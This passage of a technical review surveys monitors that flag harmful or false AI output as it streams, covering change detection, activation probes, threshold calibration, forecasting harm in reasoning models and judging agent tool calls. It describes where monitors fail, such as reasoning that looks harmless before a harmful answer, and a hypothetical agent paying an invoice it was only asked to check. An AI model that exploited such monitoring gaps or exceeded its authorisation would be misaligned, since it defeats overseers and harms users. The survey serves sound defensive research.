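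An operator can keep these tokens from the reader by holding back the newest text. A 33-token buffer would cover TrajGuard's average alarm for most attack types, and at 40 tokens per second it would delay the first words by about 0.8 seconds. Many individual alarms would still come too late, and the DeepInception average of 86 tokens is much longer than the buffer.

SentGuard checks each sentence before showing it to the reader. In a simulation with answers of about 160 tokens, stopping generation for every check added 576 ms. Letting the model write the next sentence during the check reduced the added time to 36 ms at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. However, a sentence that passes stays visible even if the next one shows that it was part of something harmful.

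## False statements: how many tokens pass before the alarm

We can't tell from TrajGuard's delays how much faster a better monitor could be. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s as "quickest change detection". *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies their theory to hallucination, in which a language model presents something false or unsupported as fact. The theory gives a lower limit on the delay, and the delays of the detectors Itkin tested were far above it.

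### Run length and delay

The average run length to false alarm is the average number of faithful tokens that pass before a monitor raises an alarm by mistake. The expected detection delay is the average number of tokens from the start of a false passage to the alarm. A higher threshold increases both, so a delay means little without the run length at the same threshold.

Itkin's main comparison uses a lax run length of 100 tokens. A typical answer in the test has about 120 tokens, so even a fully faithful answer would set off about one false alarm on average.

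### Why some delay is unavoidable

Suppose the monitor takes a measurement x at each token. While the text is faithful, x follows a distribution p₀, and from the onset it follows another distribution, p₁. The evidence from one token is the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ = ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x))

The evidence from a measurement is the natural log of the ratio between its likelihood in a false passage and its likelihood in a faithful one. A measurement ten times as likely in a false passage gives evidence of ln 10, or about 2.3, and one that is more likely in faithful text gives negative evidence. When the measurements are independent, the evidence from successive tokens adds up. D is the average evidence per token inside a false passage, in units called nats.

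The limit on delay follows in four steps:

1. A monitor that raises its alarm n tokens after the onset has by then received evidence of about nD.
2. The n measurements it has received are therefore about e^(nD) times as likely in a false passage as in faithful text.
3. Faithful text still produces similar measurements by chance, roughly once in every e^(nD) starting positions. The monitor can't tell these from a real onset, so it raises a false alarm.
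4. The run length therefore can't be much more than e^(nD). If the operator wants a run length of γ, then e^(nD) must be at least about γ, which gives

n ≥ ln γ / D

This argument is only a sketch. Gary Lorden proved a precise version in 1971, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) presents it along with later results. The proof concerns very long run lengths, so the formula is approximate at γ = 100.

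Itkin estimated D at 3.5 nats for the measurements in the test. The minimum delay is then ln 100 / 3.5 = 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A second way of estimating D gave 2.8 nats and a minimum of 1.6 tokens.

The minimum delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so a much longer run length adds little to it. Allowing one false alarm in 12,000 tokens, or about one in a hundred answers, raises the minimum to 2.7 tokens, and allowing one in ten million tokens raises it to 4.6. In principle, a monitor could therefore run over very long texts with few false alarms and still react within a few tokens.

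### The CUSUM rule

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, approaches this limit as the run length grows. E. S. Page published it in 1954. The rule adds each token's evidence to a running total but never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Setting h to ln γ is enough for a run length of about γ.

In faithful text the evidence is negative on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. Without the floor at zero, a long faithful opening would push the total far down, and a later false passage would have to offset that drop before the total could rise above zero. With the floor, the total equals the strongest evidence from any run of tokens ending at the current one, so the operator doesn't have to guess the length of the false passage, as they would with a fixed window.

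In the invented example from the first section, harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The evidence from a score x is then 3x − 4.5. Two harmless tokens that score −0.3 and 0.4, followed by two harmful ones that score 2.8 and 3.3, give evidence of −5.4, −3.3, 3.9 and 5.4. The total goes 0, 0, 3.9, 9.3 and passes a threshold of 4.6 at the second harmful token. The threshold would have to be about 16 to keep false alarms to about one in a hundred texts of 100,000 tokens. The total would reach it after about four harmful tokens, compared with seven for the 16-token window. But this comparison favors CUSUM, because it uses the exact distributions of both kinds of score, which no real monitor has.

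### How real detectors compared with the limit

Itkin tested several detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied material and in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. Of the 2,700 test answers, 943 had at least one such passage. The detectors received 33 measurements per token: statistics of the text, scores for whether one text follows from another, and the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. The measurements didn't include activations, so the results don't show how well a probe could do.

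| Detector, at a run length of 100 | Average delay on the onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network (passes a memory from token to token) | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A CUSUM that modelled the two distributions with a simple formula took about 41 tokens to raise the alarm, because the formula fitted the 33 measurements badly. The recurrent network did better because it learned its evidence score from labelled examples.

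The delays in the table exclude onsets the detector missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. According to the paper's abstract, every detector caught under a third of the onsets, but in its results the decision trees caught 40%.

In some of these misses, the detector raised an alarm before the false passage began. Itkin counted only the first alarm in each answer, so an early alarm made the answer a miss even if the detector would have caught the false passage. This must have happened often at one false alarm per 100 tokens. It probably explains why the recurrent network with CUSUM caught more onsets (32%) when Itkin doubled the run length, although a stricter threshold normally catches fewer.

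Random alarms would also do fairly well on these measures. Itkin's figures suggest that about 80 of an answer's roughly 126 tokens came after the onset. An alarm that went off at random once per 100 tokens would catch roughly a third of the onsets, with an average delay of about 35 tokens. The linear classifier did little better than this rough estimate. The recurrent network's alarms came much sooner than random ones would, so its scores carried information about the onset.

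### Why better scores helped more than accumulation

The delay fell from 30.8 tokens to 11.5 between the linear classifier and the recurrent network with CUSUM. Itkin split this gain into three parts:

- Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees, which still judged each token separately, saved 12.9 tokens.
- Adding CUSUM to the decision trees' scores saved another 4.5.
- Replacing the trees with the recurrent network saved 1.9, which could be due to chance.

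About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from scoring each token better. The formula for the limit helps explain this once D is replaced by I, the evidence per token that a particular score actually delivers. That evidence was 0.35 nats for the linear classifier and 0.78 for the recurrent network, which gives predicted delays of 13 and 6 tokens. Both detectors took about twice as long as predicted, but the predicted ratio between their delays was about right.

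CUSUM can add up only the evidence that the scores contain. For scores that are roughly normally distributed,

I ≈ 2m² / σ²

where m is half the distance between the average scores of faithful and false tokens, and σ is the spread of the faithful ones. Doubling the separation relative to the spread would cut the delay to a quarter. Multiplying every score by two would change nothing, because m and σ would both double.

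The comparison may understate the value of accumulating information across tokens. Several of the 33 measurements were averages or running totals over earlier tokens, so even the detectors that classified one token at a time used some history. The delays also come from different sets of onsets, because the decision trees caught more than the recurrent network did.

Short false passages also contain few tokens from which to accumulate evidence. The unsupported passages in RAGTruth average about 11 tokens. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) reports a median of six to eight, depending on the model. As a result, many of the alarms in Itkin's test came after the false passage had ended.

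Snel and Oh also found that the first token of a false passage stands out most. The model's uncertainty about its next token distinguished these first tokens from faithful ones with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, which is close to guessing. For example, a model may be uncertain as it begins to invent a surname, but much less so after the first syllable. When most of the evidence is in one token, judging each token separately loses little information. According to Xie and colleagues, this kind of rule also has the highest chance of raising the alarm at the moment of change. Snel and Oh tested only simple measures based on output probabilities, and they leave open whether activations show the same pattern.

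Short passages also limit how rare false alarms can be. At 0.78 nats per token, an eight-token passage supplies about 6.2 nats, which is enough for a run length of only about 500 tokens. An operator who wants one false alarm in 10,000 tokens would miss most passages of this length, however well the monitor adds up the evidence. CUSUM is much better suited to harmful answers that continue for hundreds of tokens and to long chains of reasoning, where an early error can affect every later step. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination in such chains as an evolving state and tracks it with a signal that accumulates over the steps so far.

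Itkin tried to improve the scores by having the model answer five more times and measuring how much the new answers contradicted the sentence containing each token. This added information in principle, but the detector did not raise the alarm any sooner. Itkin suggests that activations might also provide better evidence.

### Probes for invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a model's activations to flag invented facts as the model wrote them. They looked for made-up entities, such as people, dates and citations, because an entity covers a definite set of tokens. A monitor that judges whole claims usually has to wait for the end of the sentence.

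Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in a large set of long answers and labeled it as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, the procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on one of the model's late layers. If the model writes "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, a loss that treats all tokens alike would also raise the scores of "born" and "in". So they gradually shifted the loss from every token's score to only the highest score in each entity, much as Sharma and colleagues had done for Claude's answer classifier.

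On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71 and takes far more compute. With a threshold that flagged 10% of the real entities, the probe detected 65% of the invented ones. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised this to 72%. Unlike the linear probe alone, these additions can change what the model writes, although a penalty during training kept its output nearly the same.

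The study doesn't report how many tokens pass before the alarm. An entity counts as caught if any of its tokens scores above the threshold, so a correct alarm comes by the entity's last token, often within a few tokens. The test on long answers scored only the tokens inside entities, but a live monitor also scores the tokens between them, and any of those could set off a false alarm. The 10% false alarm rate is per entity, so an answer that names 15 real people and places would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

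Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that stopped answering a short factual question as soon as one token's score passed a threshold, and replied that it did not know. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The monitor raised that accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the method too unreliable for production use.

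They also found that probes should be trained on answers as long as those they will monitor. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained only on long ones had an AUROC less than 0.05 lower than probes trained on short ones.

### One verdict on a long answer

Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether a finished answer contains false statements, perhaps to attach a warning. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) compared ways of combining activations for this purpose. Their test included long answers (median length about 740 tokens) from Obeso and colleagues' data. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked entities had no support.

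Their own detector turns each token's activation into 256 learned features and keeps each feature's highest value across the answer. A linear layer turns these 256 values into one score. Like the MultiMax probe for Gemini, the detector can combine evidence from different parts of the text.

| What the detector uses | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.623 | 0.633 |
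| Average score of the top 10% of tokens | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| Mean of each feature | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.783 | 0.739 |

Using only the last token worked poorly, as it did in Ronchetti's tests on long prompts. The maximum beat the mean by less than the dilution from averaging would suggest. Fujikawa and Sato show that averaging also weakens training. If a feature responds to only 10 of 740 tokens, averaging makes its gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, at least 74 times smaller, provided the activations are of similar size. Even so, the maximum and the mean performed equally well on the larger model.

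The labels may explain this. An answer with one false date among 50 correct facts counts as factual here, so the detector has to estimate how much of the answer is false. The mean suits that task, as it suited McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. On short answers to single questions, where one wrong name makes the answer false, the maximum beat the mean in all 12 comparisons.

Taking the maximum works only after the detector has learned useful features. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of each raw activation, it did worse than the mean in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

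The detector updates its maximum values as the model writes, so it doesn't have to store past activations. On the short answers, it added a median of 0.5% to the response time. It could in principle produce a score at every token, but the researchers tested only its classification of complete answers.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

None of these detectors has a guarantee about how often it will be wrong. Schirmer and colleagues add one to their stopping rule, which raises the alarm at the first safety score below a fixed threshold. The rule uses no running total and, unlike TrajGuard, doesn't require several bad scores in a row.

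To set the threshold, the operator collects n safe sequences and records the lowest score in each one. If k of them would trigger an alarm at a given threshold, that threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. With 199 safe sequences and a limit of 5%, at most nine may trigger an alarm. The operator then chooses the highest threshold that meets this condition. The false alarm rate on new sequences will be at most 5% on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but a particular set can be unlucky. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets. It sets a more cautious threshold and usually needs more data.

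The same method can instead limit the share of unsafe sequences missed. The operator must choose which error to limit, because a single threshold can't keep both error rates within arbitrary limits. Neither version guarantees anything about the delay before the alarm.

Calibrating on complete sequences treats each sequence as one observation, so the scores within it may depend on one another in any way. Basic CUSUM theory assumes independent measurements, but neighbouring scores from Itkin's recurrent network had a correlation of 0.94. A correction for such correlation predicted a delay of 126 tokens, about ten times the actual delay. So for long texts, calibrating on complete sequences is a sounder way to set a threshold than using a formula for the run length.

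### Tests against a method that uses the whole history

Schirmer and colleagues compared their rule with *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), a method designed for AI agents. E-valuator estimates how much more likely all the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio passes a threshold. One version uses 1/ε as the threshold, which is valid if the estimated ratio is exact. The other sets the threshold from the highest ratio reached in each of a set of successful runs.

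A separate model scored each step of math solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. The simple rule kept false alarms within its limits. E-valuator did too, except that its fixed-threshold version exceeded the limit on Mistral at the 5% and 10% settings, presumably because its estimated ratios were inexact.

E-valuator caught more of the wrong solutions than the simple rule, but its alarms came later on average, while the simple rule raised its alarms about halfway through. Schirmer and colleagues count the earlier alarms in favour of the simple rule, but they averaged the delay only over the solutions each method caught. If E-valuator also caught difficult cases in which the error showed up late, its average delay would rise even if it was just as fast as the simple rule on the others. Like TrajGuard, they measured the delay from the start of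 the text, not from the error.

Sadhuka and colleagues had found the reverse in their own tests. Across six datasets, E-valuator halted failing runs earlier than thresholds on the raw scores, including one calibrated the same way. The two sets of tests used different tasks and scores, so it isn't clear which method is generally faster.

The quality of the score made a larger difference, as in Itkin's experiments. On FineHarm, the simple rule caught nearly all the harmful answers when it used scores from the Streaming Content Monitor, which was trained on that dataset. On conversations from red-teamers, with scores from the general guard model Llama Guard, every method caught fewer than 80%. On the mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the separate model's scores with Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. With false alarms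 limited to 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%. They didn't test activations, which take only slightly more computation to obtain and may be more informative.

### Do long generations meet the assumptions?

The guarantee requires the calibration sequences and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical behaviour. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this assumption is hard to justify once a model is in use. Users change their prompts in response to earlier answers, tools feed results back into the conversation, and the developer updates the model.

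A threshold calibrated on short answers will usually raise more false alarms on long ones. The calibration set therefore needs the same proportion of long sequences as real traffic, and long sequences are the most expensive to collect and label.

Even when the assumption holds, the false alarm rate is an average over all safe sequences. A limit of 5% allows a service to interrupt 1% of cooking questions and half of chemistry questions, if chemistry questions are rare.

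Attackers deliberately break the assumption by looking for prompts unlike those in the calibration set, and they can try many times. Xie points out that when people prompt repeatedly and choose which answers to use, the guarantees need to hold however long they continue.

Xie also proposes monitoring the monitor itself. An operator could run a change detector such as CUSUM over successive conversations, using a score such as the rate at which users correct the model. An alarm would mean that the old calibration may no longer hold, and the operator may have to collect new sequences and set the threshold again.

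## Reasoning models: an alarm before the thinking ends

Most of the delays discussed so far were counted in tokens the user might already have read. A reasoning model gives the monitor more time because it writes a long chain of thought before it starts the answer. If the service holds the reasoning back, an alarm during this phase comes before the user has seen anything. At 40 tokens per second, a warning halfway through 4,000 tokens of reasoning comes 50 seconds before the answer begins, whereas TrajGuard's alarms came after the answer had started.

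To raise an alarm before the thinking ends, the monitor has to predict an answer the model hasn't written yet. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested how well a simple probe can do this.

### A probe on unfinished reasoning

The study used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: three from the s1.1 series and two that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Learning to reason had weakened these models' safety training, so they refused some harmful requests and answered others. The requests came from three public collections: StrongReject (313 requests), SORRY-Bench (450) and HarmBench (200).

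The researchers had each model write its reasoning, then truncated the reasoning after every sentence and generated an answer from each truncated version. An automated evaluator labelled the answers safe or unsafe. With reasoning limited to 500 tokens, the StrongReject requests produced 10,263 examples for s1.1-7B.

The probe reads a single activation, from the last token of the latest sentence at the model's last layer, rather than pooling activations over a window. The researchers compressed each activation to 50 numbers, trained a linear classifier on them, and tested it on new requests. In the main test, the probe predicts what the model would answer if it stopped thinking at that point, which is easier than predicting the answer many sentences ahead.

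### Comparison with people and text monitors

The table gives F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which covers all thresholds. F1 here measures how well safe answers, rather than harmful ones, are recognised. The text monitors were GPT-4.1-nano, a small fine-tuned classifier and the collections' own harmfulness classifiers. The table gives no PR-AUC for GPT-4.1-nano.

| Model and test | F1, probe | F1, best text monitor | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text monitor |
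|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 78.8 | 58.2 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

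The probe had the best F1 in every row, but it did not lead on PR-AUC for the two DeepSeek models, so its advantage over text depends partly on the measure and the model.

In a smaller test of 60 examples, seven graduate students also did worse than the probe. Their average F1 was 52 if they had studied 100 labelled examples first and 57 if they hadn't. GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe, even with the 100 examples in its prompt. OpenAI's policy didn't allow the researchers to fine-tune GPT-4.1 for the task, so the comparison doesn't show how well a strong text monitor could do after training.

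### How much reasoning the probe needs

Chan and colleagues then used the probe to forecast, applying it partway through the reasoning and comparing its prediction with the answer the model gave after it finished reasoning. For s1.1-7B, F1 rose in a roughly straight line from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. They consider the prediction reliable from roughly the halfway point, where the line gives an F1 of about 64. On the DeepSeek models, F1 levelled off, so waiting longer helped less.

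They also trained separate probes for fixed distances. After reading 30 to 40 sentences, these probes had an F1 of 50 to 60 for the answer 50 sentences later. After five sentences or fewer, F1 for distant answers was 35 to 40. The general probe did better, which the researchers take as a sign that the model largely settles its answer early. It could also have done better because it had more training data, since it can learn from every cut, while each fixed distance supplies only one example per request.

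These scores are for single readings. With a 4,000-token limit, s1.1-7B wrote an average of 239 sentences per request, and the study doesn't report how often a monitor that checked after every sentence would raise a false alarm.

### A decision or a topic

The probe scored an F1 of 50 before any reasoning, well above the 27 that random guessing scored in the main test, so much of the signal must come from the request itself. All the requests were harmful, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising harm alone. But it could learn, for example, that a model tends to refuse questions about weapons and answer questions about fraud. Testing on new requests doesn't rule this out if they cover the same subjects.

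Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found an even earlier signal in four newer models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe on the activation of the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. They chose harder harmful requests than those in the standard collections, so obvious cases are unlikely to explain all of the probe's accuracy. A control classifier that used only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance. The probe's predictions could still depend on the request's topic, because the activation also contains information about the request.

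A stricter test compares several runs of the same request, so the probe can't rely on the topic. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, ran this test on Qwen3-4B with 82 requests that led to a harmful answer in some runs and a safe one in others. Their best probe took the highest 16-token mean and had an AUROC of 0.696 over all runs. Between runs of the same request, this fell to 0.597, not far above chance. The reasoning contained some information about how a particular run would end, but the probe extracted little of it. The probe used activations from another model, Qwen2.5-32B, as that model processed the finished reasoning, and Qwen3-4B's own activations might reveal more.

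Attempts to predict whether an answer will be correct have had a similar problem. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758 after 48 tokens of reasoning, compared with 0.515 for simple text features. But on a fresh set of questions, text features did about as well as the activations, although the activations still carried some signal for distinguishing between two answers to the same question.

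Early accuracy also depends on how hard the test is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict which multiple-choice answer DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B would give. On questions that mainly required recall, the probes were accurate almost from the start of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved gradually. Warnings will probably come later for requests whose harm becomes clear only as the model works through them.

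### Why the reasoning text can mislead

According to Chan and colleagues, text monitors fail because the reasoning often contains signs of both refusal and compliance. In one example, s1.1 wrote that a task was illegal and that it should not help, then gave the instructions anyway.

Ri and colleagues' experiments support this. They had language models mark each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Wherever the reasoning switched between refusal and compliance, they cut it off before and after the switch and generated 100 answers from each point. Between 71% and 92% of the switches, depending on the model, made no significant difference to the answers. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. A sentence such as "I should refuse" is therefore weak evidence of a refusal.

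The text still has some influence. When a change of sides affected the answers, it nearly always moved them in the direction the text suggested. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of R1-Distill-Llama-8B to make it comply. This reversed 39% of refusals when the written reasoning stayed in place and 70% when they removed it.

A monitor that reads the text can use this information. When Guan and colleagues compared runs of the same request, two text monitors with access to the reasoning scored 0.708 and 0.798, compared with 0.597 for the probe. Individual sentences can mislead, but that doesn't mean activations are generally a better guide than the text as a whole.

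Probe readings of activations can also be misleading. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusals and tracked its score through the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, then dropped sharply, and the model complied. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and replies to ordinary chat, so a high score may have meant only that the model had recognised the harm. Models with better safety training, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

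### Results on newer models

The most direct successor is *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models, including four from the Qwen3 family and two from Gemma 4. It confirms that a probe can predict a harmful answer from the prompt and the reasoning, and it shows that pooling across tokens improves the prediction. When trained on the models' own reasoning, probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.86, while probes that kept the highest value of each learned feature reached 0.96. When trained on labelled texts placed in a fixed template, they averaged 0.71 and 0.92. Chan and colleagues' single-token probe may therefore understate what activations can reveal.

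Prediction improved gradually as the probe read more reasoning, up to about 1,000 tokens. This suggests that the reasoning adds information beyond the prompt, although the AUROC values may be high largely because the test set mixes harmful and harmless requests. Language models that judged the reasoning scored between 0.66 and 0.88, but they had no special training and didn't see the request.

The probes did much worse when the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, which is where an operator would need them most. These made up 3% to 12% of cases, and at a 5% false positive rate the probes caught only about 40% of them. Some of the labels are debatable. In one example, the model planned harmless prank calls and then suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker.

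Performance also fell on a different collection of requests, where the probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.31, worse than guessing. Chrabąszcz and colleagues raised this to 0.80, without training on the new collection, by using a second classifier based on features of the score over time, such as its trend and final value.

A monitor may catch a harmful run only after the answer has begun. In a test of running alarms on Qwen3-4B, Guan and colleagues' rolling probe caught 59% of harmful runs and flagged 5.8% of safe ones, but it raised the alarm before the answer began in only 22% of harmful runs.

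### Forecasting harm and detecting it

Forecasting a harmful answer is a different task from detecting harm that the model has already written in its reasoning. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes three kinds of failure that call for different alarms:

| Failure | Reasoning | Answer | Should a forecast raise an alarm? | Should a detector raise an alarm during the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Harmful | Harmful | Yes | Yes |
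| Leak | Harmful | Refusal | No | Yes |
| Escape | Looks harmless | Harmful | Yes | No |

A leak matters if users can read the reasoning, as they can with open models. A service that hides the reasoning can focus on monitoring the answer. An escape is harder to catch. In one example, the reasoning treated the request as fictional game content, but the answer contained usable harmful recipes.

Some systems use a detector to make forecasts. *Self-ReSET* (2026) defines a point in the reasoning as unsafe if a harmful completion has become highly likely, but it finds these points with a guard model that labels each token. These labels can wrongly predict a harmful completion when a model discusses something dangerous before refusing.

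Continuing the same partial reasoning many times gives a better label for a forecast. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses this method to study wrong answers. It labels each piece of partial reasoning with the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. For harm, the label would be 0.3 if three of ten continuations ended in a harmful answer. With a single final outcome, the same reasoning would be labelled 0 or 1 depending on chance. Generating all the continuations takes extra compute, but the operator needs them only for training and testing.

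### What an uncertain warning can justify

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests would lead to a harmful answer, and a probe flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It would raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

That is good enough to justify a closer check. In a cascade, a text monitor would have to read the reasoning so far for fewer than 6% of requests. This adds no delay for the user if the monitor finishes before the reasoning ends, and otherwise the operator can hold back the answer until it does.

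The operator can also wait for the whole answer and judge the answer itself instead of the forecast. Guan and colleagues did this with a version of Qwen2.5-14B whose safety training had worn off during later fine-tuning. Blocking the answers their probe flagged reduced the attack success rate from 50% to 4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

Intervening in the reasoning has worse side effects. Ri and colleagues tested a method that inserts safety reminders while the model thinks. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, it reduced compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 33% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 45%. Inserting reminders only after an alarm would spare most users these needless refusals, but false alarms could still cause some.

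Chan and colleagues suggest that early warnings could be used to stop the reasoning before it leads to a harmful response. With six false alarms for every correct one, it would be hard to defend ending the request or penalising the user's account. A low score doesn't justify leaving the answer unmonitored, since the model may still comply after reasoning that pointed to a refusal.

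## Agents: harm that no single message shows

When a chatbot's answer is harmful, the harm is usually visible in the text. An agent also calls tools, such as programs that send email, change files or make payments, and a harmful call can look exactly like a harmless one. Suppose a user asks an agent to check an invoice, and the agent pays it. The payment call names the right supplier and amount, and is harmful only because the user authorised a check, not a payment, perhaps hundreds of steps earlier. No short window covers both the request and the call, so a probe that reads the call depends on what the model's activations still contain about the request.

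*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) uses a similar example to distinguish two kinds of harm. Harmful content, such as instructions for turning a drone into a weapon, is visible in the request or action itself. Whether tool use is unsafe depends on how the action fits the rest of the run, including what the user authorised, where the instruction came from and what the called tool expects. Jiao and Anderson tested whether models represent both kinds of harm internally, then built a monitor called TACIT.

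### Pairs that differ only in a tool's description

To isolate unsafe tool use, Jiao and Anderson took 180 pairs of runs from TraceSafe, a public benchmark. The two runs in each pair have the same messages and final action, and differ only in the description of the tool the agent calls. In one pair, the agent logs in to a user's Twitter account. The safe version of the login tool names its parameters "username" and "password" and explains each. The unsafe version names them "u" and "p" with no explanation, so nothing in the description shows which one should receive the password.

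A monitor ranks a pair correctly if it gives the unsafe run the higher score, so guessing would get 50% right. For three guard models, a run's score was how strongly the model favoured the verdict "unsafe" over "safe". All three ranked these pairs at or below chance, but got more than 70% right on 258 other pairs, which differed in harmful content.

The researchers then scored the same runs from the last token's activation. At each layer, they subtracted the safe run's activation from the unsafe run's, averaged the differences over many pairs and scaled the result to length 1. The resulting direction, v, gives the weights of a linear probe. They calculated v from four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. At the best layer, the probe ranked up to 94% of the held-out pairs correctly inside the guard models and up to 98% inside general-purpose models.

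A control experiment made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. In Qwen3-4B, the score separated these runs from the safe ones only 54% of the time, but from the unsafe ones 96% of the time. The activation therefore connects the agent's action with the description of the tool it used, and doesn't just register that some tool in the list has a poor description. The tool it used can be one of dozens listed before the conversation begins.

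These pairs cover a narrow kind of harm, though. The researchers didn't rerun the agents with the worse descriptions, so we don't know whether "u" and "p" would have caused a mistake, and a guard model that ignores the change isn't obviously wrong. The direction v also came from labelled pairs of exactly this type, which the guard models didn't have. None of the pairs varies what the user authorised, so the 98% doesn't show that a probe would catch the unauthorised invoice payment.

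### Why a probe can miss one kind of harm

Jiao and Anderson also calculated a direction for harmful content and compared it with the one for unsafe tool use, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity stayed near zero through most layers in both general-purpose models. Noisy estimates could also produce a value near zero, so Jiao and Anderson split each set of pairs in half and compared the directions from the two halves. Those matched well, with similarities of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama.

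Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and harmful content raises the first by 3 while unsafe tool use raises the second by 3. A probe with weights (1, 0) responds to harmful content but not to unsafe tool use. Averaging its scores over a longer window would not help, because none of the scores reflect unsafe tool use. A probe with weights (1, 1) responds to both, but training will produce such weights only if the examples include both kinds of harm.

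A further test used a single benchmark, ATBench, to rule out differences between the two sources of pairs. The researchers first removed the direction that separates unsafe runs in general from safe ones. A readout for one kind of harm then had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on that kind and only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. Removing the shared direction itself tends to push the second figure below 0.5. It makes the average of all the unsafe runs roughly coincide with the average of the safe ones, so the two harmful groups fall on opposite sides of the safe average, and a readout for one group tends to rank the other below the safe runs. The near-zero similarity is better evidence than these low values, although it covers only one type of unsafe tool use.

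### How TACIT judges a complete run

TACIT passes the whole record of a run, including the tool descriptions, messages, calls and their results, through a language model once. It summarises one layer's activations using the last token's activation, the mean over all tokens, or both joined into one list. The joined version did best in validation for both models tested, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-4B, it contains 5,120 numbers from layer 22 of 36, which an ordinary linear probe turns into a score. One refinement averages several probes, and another combines the most informative numbers from many layers.

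TACIT can check an agent's run using a different model's activations. Some test runs came from GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose activations it never used. Unlike the probes for Gemini and Claude, TACIT needs a second model to process the text, unless the agent is already the model TACIT uses. It saves time by not writing a verdict. It took 40 ms per run, compared with 53 ms for AgentDoG, a guard model made for agents, and 215 ms for Qwen3Guard, which writes about 13 tokens.

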